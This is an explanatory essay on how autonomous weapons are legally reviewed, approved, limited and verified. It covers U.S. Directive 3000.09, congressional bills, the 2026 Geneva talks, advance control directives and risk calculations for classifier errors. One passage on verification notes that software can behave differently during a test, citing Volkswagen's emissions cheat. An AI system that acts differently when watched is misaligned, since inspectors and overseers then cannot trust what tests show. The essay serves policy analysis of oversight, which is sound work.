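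*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement on these weapons. Sari wants states to specify which tasks people may delegate to a machine, in what circumstances and on what conditions. For the weapon in the desert, they would have to decide whether it may confirm that a vehicle is a launcher when no operator can check.

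## Who reviews, approves and answers for the rule

Lawyers, testers and officials approve a weapon's rule months or years before an officer launches the weapon, and they influence the rule's contents much more than that officer does.

### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Each state makes this judgement itself, and no international body checks it. States do not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Its armed services carry out the reviews, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates those for autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

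When lawyers review a rifle, they mainly consider what its bullets do to people, because a soldier will choose whom to shoot. A weapon that searches for launchers makes part of that choice itself, so its lawfulness depends on where it is used and how often it mistakes lorries for launchers there. The reviewers need test results as well as a description of the design, and they might approve the weapon for empty desert but not for farmland. They judge only the uses the military expects. The commander who launches it takes advice from other lawyers, who may know little about the tests.

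It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that recommends targets applies no force, so it is hard to call it a weapon. But a method of warfare is a way of fighting, and an army that bombs people because they are on a computer-generated list has arguably adopted a new one. Read too broadly, this argument would also cover maps and radios, which influence attacks too, and the lawyers would never finish. A sensible test might be whether the software narrows down whom or what the army will attack. Lavender would need a review if the officers who spoke to Abraham described it correctly, but probably not if it is the simple database that the IDF describes. (Israel has not joined the Protocol either.)

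Article 36 does not mention updates. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says that states should review an existing weapon after modifying it in a way that alters its function. This is easy to apply to a new warhead but hard to apply to a retrained classifier, which still does the same job, because nobody can tell from its weights whether it now does that job differently. A full review of every version is hardly practical. If engineers retrain the software weekly and a review takes two months, there will be about eight newer versions by the time it ends.

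The lawyers could instead set limits that every later version must meet, such as wrongly matching fewer than 1% of lorries. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by running each version on 300 pictures of lorries with no false matches, since a version with a 1% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 pictures. However, a retrained classifier that has begun to flag water tankers will pass easily if the pictures include no tankers. The lawyers would therefore have to approve the choice of pictures too, and reconsider it when the weapon goes somewhere new.

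### Senior approval in the United States

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review and approve some autonomous weapons, in addition to the legal review. The armed service that wants a weapon first determines whether it needs the senior review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise if the service asks.

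If the weapon does need review, three people must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the targeting logic allows for risks to anything that isn't a target, that there is a plan for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

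Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly to correct mistakes found in use. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman sign again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They look at the test results, training and controls, and confirm that lawyers have finished their review and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use.

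The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum standards of reliability. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that it required tests to "ensure" the weapon worked as intended, a stricter requirement. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can ensure how a learned rule will behave, but the three signatories must decide how much confidence is enough.

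Many weapons do not need senior review at all. The table applies the directive to examples from earlier sections.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Port battery that fires at drone boats, with a supervisor | No | The same exemption |
| Missile fired at a tank formation that an officer has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
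| Weapon that searches an area for radars or launchers | Yes | Selects its own targets and is not covered by the defensive exemptions |
| Software that recommends targets to analysts | No | Not a weapon system |
| Naval mine | No | The directive excludes mines |

The exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and ordinary procurement approval. The exemption for defence makes sense for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water, but it also covers the port battery, and the port may be full of fishing boats. The battery qualifies because the military intends it to fire at objects in defence of a place where its people work.

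Scharre also shows that the 2023 version widened this exemption. Under the old text, people had to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Now the weapon can be somewhere else on a network. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and for these the directive does not even require the attack to be urgent.

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the senior officials who sign can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for their signatures but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

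### After a change

Scharre calls the directive's new rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". The officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

This rule works well for deliberate changes. In the earlier example, a signals officer connected a munition to a program that flagged radio signals. The munition had been semi-autonomous because a person chose the coordinates. The connection made the pair an autonomous weapon, which needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Commanders may not make such a change without approval, but to follow the rule, the officer would have to realise that a networking job had created a new weapon.

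Retraining is harder to classify. Engineers who add one new rocket launcher to a classifier may sincerely think the change is small, and the directive does not specify who decides whether it is substantial. In practice, the service that owns the weapon probably decides first, since it submits the request for review. Further tests may reveal the water tankers, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order them whenever software changes produce new behaviour. But that office may soon have fewer people to run them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

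The rule on modified weapons is less useful when a weapon's surroundings change but the weapon itself does not, as when a port reopens to trade and the battery there stays the same. The directive requires the service to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, but more testing does not by itself send the weapon back to the people who approved it.

### Whether the directive still applies

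The 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association described its review process as the existing one, while Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed updating. The Pentagon had announced no replacement by early December. The defence act for 2024 requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing need not be public.

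Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe what else the Pentagon must tell Congress. (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual law that sets American defence policy.) The Pentagon must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The most recent act also requires it to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress therefore learns of a waiver only after it has been granted, possibly when the weapon is already in use.

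The same act requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, which could cover target-recommending software that the directive leaves out. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028. Assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. A program that chooses targets for a whole war might have only a few dozen users.

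### New offices and faster procedures

The directive has stayed the same, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has changed much of the organisation around it. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Around the start of July, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

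On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. A new command needs a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, explained in October that the command's funding was to come from a budget bill that might not pass.

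Procedures are also getting faster. New guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for using AI to help develop software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they defend bases and ships.

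Nobody has announced that these changes alter who signs under Directive 3000.09, but they could easily increase the number of weapons and software versions that testers and lawyers have to examine. The November memo describes the new command's mission as building unmanned forces rapidly, so a reviewer who wants another month of tests will have to ask people whose job is to work quickly.

### Proposals in Congress

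The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of the directive into law, which would stop a future defence secretary from simply withdrawing it. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would keep the existing review process and require that people be able to supervise and stop these weapons. The weapons would also have to record their target-selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

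A House proposal would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

None of this was law in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had reported its bill on 16 June, and the House had passed its version on 22 July. Both chambers released new texts on 8 December, but the texts still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels and on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones. The Arms Control Association says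 the Senate committee's June draft was meant to mandate a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, while the committee's own summary says the bill would permit one.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) would go further than the directive in several ways. Schiff introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which based its own draft largely on a different bill. S. 4697 has not become law. It would remove the exemption for local defence where the weapon's engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings, an ability the port battery needs.

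The bill would also ban uncrewed weapons from choosing their own targets after losing contact with their operators. This ban would have stopped the forty drones that kept attacking when the enemy jammed their video link, but it would also give an enemy with a good jammer an easy defence against such weapons.

### Britain, Australia and China

In Britain, which has joined the Protocol, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out weapons reviews. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, wording about as open to interpretation as the American policy's. Ministry rules issued in 2024 cover AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice, and require each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A target-recommending program that falls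 outside Directive 3000.09 in the United States would therefore have a responsible officer in Britain.

In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described legal review as one stage in its "system of control", which also includes design, testing, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after an operation. Directive 3000.09 touches on most of these too, but the Australian paper focuses much more on the decisions people make shortly before and during a mission.

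China has also joined the Protocol, so it has the same duty to review weapons. As far as outsiders know, it has not published a procedure that names the officials who approve an autonomous weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be stopped would be allowed. The ban would then cover almost none of the weapons in the table above. The paper also contains little information about how China reviews its own weapons.

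### Whether a supplier may restrict the uses of its model

Companies that make AI models have also tried to limit what armed forces may do with them. Basumallik and colleagues mention a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

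The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and officials who answer to an elected government should determine how the country fights. Officials said they did not want to use AI for either purpose but would not let a company dictate their operational decisions. A restriction could also disrupt an operation already under way. If Claude helped run an air-defence network that fires by itself, commanders would need to know beforehand whether Anthropic considered the network a fully autonomous weapon. The answer isn't obvious, because even the ship's supervised gun is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

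Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons on principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. An aircraft engine maker may also refuse to certify its engines for a use in which it expects them to fail. Anthropic also had reason to want more than a promise of lawful use, because no law forbids fully autonomous weapons as such, and the American requirement for senior review is a department policy that the department can waive or rewrite.

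A supplier is surely free to refuse a sale, and a buyer is free to go elsewhere. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, described by Basumallik and colleagues, ordered the Pentagon to prepare to rapidly adopt the best models from several suppliers, which would make any one supplier's refusal less of a problem. The Pentagon's case is strongest against a supplier that could switch off its product or change how the product behaves during a war, and much weaker against a restriction that both sides can read before they sign. If a model's maker believes the model will choose targets badly, the officials who approve the weapon ought to see the evidence, whatever the contract allows.

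### Approving a weapon and approving a mission

Three senior officials can approve a weapon for service, but their approval does not settle whether a particular commander should use it on a particular occasion. Deveraux identifies this as the main gap in American policy. Directive 3000.09 covers in detail how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives very little guidance on when to launch one. It requires commanders to act "with appropriate care" and within the law, and he notes that this could apply to any weapon. He counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the short document.

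Deveraux proposes four additions. First, the people who plan these missions would need a formal certification, much as the Army qualifies soldiers to direct artillery and air strikes. Second, a clear rule would set who may release each weapon. A weapon that searches for targets deep in enemy territory might need approval from a division or joint task force, while a battalion could release a less controversial one. Third, planners would use a checklist to set restrictions for each mission. Fourth, units would have to report unintended attacks, and outsiders would investigate them.

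Deveraux's proposal on authority involves a trade-off. A battalion commander knows the local roads but may not know that a neutral navy has just started clearing mines. A higher headquarters is more likely to know this, but it will be slower and further from the scene. Deveraux warns against keeping the decision at too high a level, which would leave units without a weapon they need. That seems right for tanks in open country, but less so for targets whose destruction could start a quarrel with another state.

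He also wants the Pentagon to declare that a lawful planning process carried out by certified staff counts as appropriate human judgement. This would give commanders a clear standard, but staff can complete every step without learning that the classifier flags water tankers.

The gap may be narrower in practice than on paper. The directive already requires the services to certify that operators are trained, and it forbids commanders from using a weapon in ways inconsistent with its testing and approval. Rules of engagement, which armed forces usually keep secret, may also specify who can release which weapons.

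### Who answers when the rule goes wrong

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for war crimes by forces under their effective control, even crimes they did not order, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For example, a general could be liable for ignoring reports that soldiers are shooting prisoners. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

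The commander can still be personally guilty of a crime. Someone who launches a weapon at a town, knowing that it cannot tell buses from tanks, has carried out an indiscriminate attack. But war crimes usually require intent, and international courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Most bad outcomes involve neither intent nor recklessness. For example, the U.S. military found that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had not even been negligent.

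In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would create a responsibility gap. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and they cannot foresee each choice. The commander who launches it does not control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons in war if none of them could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing.

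One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without having chosen the result. In the desert example, the weapon's 1% error rate gave it a 33% chance of mistaking a passing lorry for a launcher. An officer who knows this and launches the weapon with no other safeguard is responsible for endangering the drivers, even though nobody could have predicted which lorry it would hit. If the testers had wrongly reported an error rate of 0.1%, the officer would have calculated a risk of about 4%, and much of the responsibility would move to whoever produced or approved that figure.

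This reply covers known risks but not errors that careful people had no reason to expect. Sparrow's gap is real in those cases. It also arises in ordinary accidents, such as when an aircraft part fails even though everyone did their job. The gap is worse for a learned rule because, when nobody can read the rule, it is much easier to claim that nobody could have known about the error.

Schiff's bill tries to close the gap by making a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This ensures that a specific officer is accountable and gives that officer a strong reason to ask hard questions beforehand. But the officer could be a general who has never heard of the mission, and it would be unjust to punish someone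 for an error that no reasonable questions would have revealed.

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war even when no individual is guilty, and it may have to pay compensation. But an honest mistake made after every feasible check may not violate the law, and any payment to the victims would then be voluntary.

Suppose the port battery sinks a fishing boat six months after the port reopens. The programmers reported the 1% false-alarm rate accurately. The lawyers approved the battery for a closed port and recorded that condition in their file. An operator had eight seconds to stop the gun and saw only a flag on a screen. The commander who switched the battery on has since left, and the new commander found it running. Unless the file never reached the new commander, they bear most of the blame, because only they could see both the conditions of the approval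 and the fishing boats in the harbour.

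## Limits placed on an approved rule

The new commander at the port found the battery running because nothing in its approval required anyone to switch it off. The approval could have ended on a set date or when the first grain ship arrived. Diplomats, lawyers and researchers have proposed many such limits, partly because people can judge attacks in advance only if the range of possible attacks is narrow.

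In their 2023 report, the experts in Geneva called for limits on types of target, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the 18 December draft of its *Rolling text* (2025), the group asks states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft gives no figures, so a state could set limits as high as ten years and ten thousand engagements for a weapon.

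### Types of target

A limit on the type of target stops staff from extending an approval for missile launchers to the lorries that supply them. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects, such as a bus that has been carrying soldiers, may be back in civilian use by the time of the attack. Earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

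The ICRC also proposed banning weapons that people set off by their presence, proximity or contact, and weapons with a target profile that represents people. Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, it worries that police forces would start using such weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and a sensor cannot determine whether that condition is met. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of them.

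Neither proposal prevents misidentification. A weapon restricted to warships will still attack a ferry that its software classifies as a warship. The limits could also put an army at a serious disadvantage, because it could not use these weapons against infantry or against civilian lorries that the enemy has taken over. Lawyers could also disagree about whether a fishing boat full of explosives is military by nature, and a port would need protection from the boat before they settled the question.

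### Area, duration and number of engagements

If a weapon is active for T hours in an area that λ harmless vessels enter each hour, and it wrongly matches a fraction f of them, the expected number of mistakes is λTf. With 20 vessels an hour and an error rate of 1%, that is 4.8 mistakes in a day but 0.4 in two hours. Halving the area would roughly halve λ if traffic is spread evenly.

The same limits also reduce the number of real targets the weapon finds, so they make any particular attack more likely to be right only if people use them to choose a quieter place or time.

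An area limit keeps the weapon in waters that the approver has studied, but it cannot keep a neutral navy's minesweepers out of them. A time limit shortens the period in which the minesweepers might turn up. Both limits help an enemy who learns about them and waits outside the boundary or arrives after the weapon has switched off. They also make a search less likely to find a target. If launchers come into view at random, once every two hours on average, a weapon has a 63% chance of detecting at least one in a two-hour search but only a 39% chance in a one-hour search. An area limit also depends on accurate navigation, and an enemy may be able to jam satellite signals.

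A cap on the number of engagements prevents an approval from covering more attacks as the supply of weapons grows. If the brigade commander had approved twenty interceptor attacks a week, the brigade would have needed a new decision when deliveries rose from ten a week to 1,000.

A cap does not affect which targets the weapon attacks. In the reopened port, where 68% of alarms are false, a battery with a cap of three would hit two harmless vessels on average, and there is a 31% chance that all three would be harmless. But the battery would then stop, and somebody would have to find out why it had reached the cap. The drawback is that an enemy can use up the cap by sending three cheap decoys before the real attack.

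### Expiry and breaking off

An expiry date ends the approval itself, whereas a time limit ends only one activation. If the battery's approval had lasted 30 days, the commander would have had to consider the port's traffic again within a month of the port reopening. An expiry date is therefore the most direct protection against a forgotten approval. It works only if whoever renews the approval checks what has changed, and a busy officer may sign without checking. An approval might also expire during an attack. To avoid leaving the port undefended, the battery could switch at expiry to a mode in which a person approves each shot.

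A condition for breaking off can stop a weapon much sooner than an expiry date if the weapon can measure the right thing. The port battery's radar can count vessels, so the approval could require the battery to stop firing by itself once it counts more than, say, 150 in a day. Loss of the radio link could be another condition, as in Schiff's bill.

However, someone has to think of each condition beforehand. A vessel count would not reveal a ceasefire, and four minesweepers would hardly change the count. An enemy can also trigger the conditions on purpose, for example by sending a large group of fishing boats.

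Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate would still be acceptable if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission.

### A minimum time for human decision

S. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, begins her chapter *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* by quoting Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that people who verify targets and start lethal attacks need "sufficient time to be deliberative". The December draft contains no such requirement, though it includes a request that states reduce automation bias.

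A minimum time per target would prevent supervision from lapsing when a military adds more machines. The operator with forty drones had fifteen seconds for each target. With a one-minute minimum, one operator could supervise ten drones, and the army would need four operators or have to accept fewer attacks.

The same minimum would be impractical against missiles. A minute's thought would leave the ship in the earlier example only 23 of its 83 seconds to shoot the missile down, and a missile travelling at three times the speed of sound would hit before the minute was over. Any general minimum would therefore need an exemption for missile defence.

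Extra time to decide also doesn't help operators who lack good information. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute, but their display wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile.

### No unapproved learning

Under the December draft, a weapon must not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during use. According to a UN transcript, in September the chair replaced vague terms of this kind with "material", which he considered clearer, though there seems to be little difference.

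The term "mission parameters" may be the bigger problem. A weapon could keep the same target list, area and time limit while its classifier learned to recognize launchers differently. It would then attack different objects even though its parameters had not changed. A stricter limit would forbid any change to the classifier until officials had approved it.

This limit would kethe rule in use identical to the approved rule. It would not protect against changes in the surroundings, or against engineers who retrain the software and describe it as maintenance. A separate paragraph of the draft asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The military drawback is delay. If the enemy discovers that a certain paint hides its launchers, the weapon will keep missing them until engineers train a new version and somebody approves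 it.

### Advance control directives

Devitt argues that careful moral reasoning cannot be sped up much, so people should do it before an operation and write down the result. She calls this document an advance control directive, after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. It would govern a machine while people cannot intervene because events are too fast, there is no radio contact, or the machine does so little for so long that nobody could keep watching it.

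A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people who know the operation. They would rehearse missions in simulation, slowing fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them. The commander who signs would need to know the machine intimately. Senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they accept ultimate responsibility.

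Each country would settle the details, but Devitt lists nine things the directive would probably contain. It would describe the machine, the surroundings in which it works properly, the missions it may carry out, its legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for what, set out safety procedures, explain how to recover a damaged machine, and require records for a later review. The directive should also cover failures to act. Devitt asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

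She says comparatively little about how a directive ends. It applies for "a specified temporal period", and the machine transfers its records when contact resumes.

A better rule may be to treat a control directive like a medical care directive, which applies only while patients cannot decide for themselves. The control directive could lapse as soon as the commander had both a working link and enough time to choose. Devitt also points out that a care directive loses validity if the patient received misleading or insufficient information. By the same reasoning, an approval based on a 1% error rate should end once someone discovers that the rate is 5%.

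In other respects the comparison is weak. Patients may refuse treatment because the body is their own, whereas a commander decides about other people, who have not consented. Devitt replies that commanders also take risks, such as legal responsibility and lasting distress over harm they have caused. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but not the kind of authority that patients have over themselves.

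A doctor can interpret a care directive when something unexpected happens, perhaps with help from a relative who knew the patient's wishes. Even so, Devitt cites extensive evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because medical conditions change quickly and patients cannot foresee enough of them. She takes this as a serious warning. She replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a small set of functions that their commanders can plan for, and that they will not depart from an agreement. The restriction is an advantage, but strict obedience helps only when the directive fits the situation, and situations are at least as hard to predict in war as in illness.

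Devitt argues that if a particular use of autonomous weapons is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She doesn't argue that armed forces should use these weapons. Her claim seems right, and such a directive would have helped the new commander at the port.

### One approval, written twice

Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats guard a group of anchored warships against drone boats. A hurried commander might write:

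> Patrol boats 1 and 2 may engage hostile drone boats approaching the anchorage until further notice.

A more careful commander might write:

> Patrol boats 1 and 2 may fire at drone boats of the three types on the attached list, inside the zone extending 3 kilometres from the ships, between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. tonight. The duty officer decides on any target more than 90 seconds from the ships. The boats may fire by themselves at nearer targets unless the officer has forbidden it. After four engagements, or if more than five other vessels are in the zone, the boats may fire only at targets that the duty officer approves. If the radio link fails, they must hold fire. The boats must run software version 12 with learning switched off. This approval ends at 4 a.m., but the squadron commander may renew it after reading the latest traffic report.

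At 1 a.m. a storm drives forty fishing boats towards the anchorage at 8 knots. At night the classifier wrongly flags 5% of small fishing boats as drone boats, so it will flag about two of the forty. An enemy drone boat follows them in at 40 knots.

| Event | Loose approval | Approval with limits |
|---|---|---|
| The first fishing boats enter the zone | The patrol boats fire at any that the classifier flags | Flagged boats are about 12 minutes from the ships, so the duty officer checks them on camera |
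| The sixth fishing boat enters | Nothing changes | The patrol boats stop firing by themselves |
| All forty are inside | The patrol boats have probably fired at about two | The officer has probably checked about two |
| The drone boat enters | The patrol boats fire if the classifier flags it | The officer has less than two and a half minutes to find it among the flagged boats |
| 4 a.m. | The patrol boats stay active | The approval ends |

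If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that the patrol boats fire at at least one fishing boat under the loose approval is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since boats from the same harbour look alike, so the classifier might flag none of them or many.

The patrol boats fire at whatever the classifier flags, whether or not it is hostile. The hurried commander could still truthfully say that the approval covered only hostile boats.

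The limits protect the fishermen but put the sailors at more risk. If the enemy jams the link just before the drone boat arrives, the patrol boats will not fire, and the warships will have to defend themselves. That may be acceptable for warships with their own guns and alert crews, but a commander guarding an unarmed ammunition ship might well choose a looser condition.

Engineers also have to turn most of the written limits into settings, and small mistakes can make those limits ineffective. For example, if the engagement counter resets to zero whenever the software restarts, the boats may fire more than four times.

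### The talks in Geneva

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought this deadline would realistically be missed.

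The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after several late changes. The day before, the chair had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

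States then discussed the next step at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said these weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form. Britain and China hoped for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

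The decision came on 21 November, at the end of the review conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to JURIST that count includes states that are only open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

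Because of this opposition, the conference did not authorise treaty negotiations. Instead, it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Guardian quoted the mandate as asking states "to elaborate by consensus" such an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

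The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions have some merit. The group previously had to list possible elements of an instrument and now has to draft one, but the United States and Russia can still block the final text.

The instrument's wording may matter more than whether it is binding. The December draft puts the limits on targets, area, duration and engagements under a paragraph about what states "should" do, so even a binding treaty with that wording would leave them more or less optional. A non-binding text with specific figures might have more effect if armed forces copied the figures into their own orders.

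### Checking another state's limits

Most limits on an approved rule are software settings, so arms inspectors cannot check them the way they count missiles or measure a launcher to see what fits in it. Of two physically identical patrol boats, one might have a cap of four engagements and the other no cap, and a technician could add or remove the cap in seconds.

States have shown little interest in outside scrutiny. The December draft encourages them to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and trade secrets. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports criticism that the draft borrows from the treaty on cluster munitions but omits that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the day the group adopted its report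 that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

Physical limits are the easiest to check because inspectors could examine a battery or a missile magazine without seeing any code. A drone whose battery lasts an hour cannot search for ten hours, and a boat with four missiles cannot fire a fifth without reloading. States could therefore agree to limit the size of batteries and magazines instead of software settings, though they would give up endurance that they also want for harmless tasks such as surveillance.

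A state could also let inspectors watch a test in which the weapon holds fire outside its zone, but they would learn only how that copy behaved that day. Software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

To avoid the objection to sharing source code, a state could deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software. This is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters even one character. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a weapon. A match would show that nobody had changed the file, including by retraining, but not what the software does or whether the weapon uses the same file in war. For a network of sensors and launchers, inspectors might not even know which computers to examine, since EJIL: Talk! points out that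 it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination will make up the weapon.

The same method could protect records. Each patrol boat could log its targets, its settings and the officer's decisions, and its navy could deposit a fingerprint of the log every day. If another country later accused the navy of sinking a fishing boat, the navy could open that day's log and prove that nobody had rewritten it since. The method would not prevent the navy from refusing to open the log or from keeping false logs from the start.

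Without such records, outsiders can see only the results of attacks. A wreck 10 kilometres outside a declared zone is good evidence that a limit failed or never existed. But if the wreck is inside the zone, outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone decided on the attack or whether an officer had a minute to do so.

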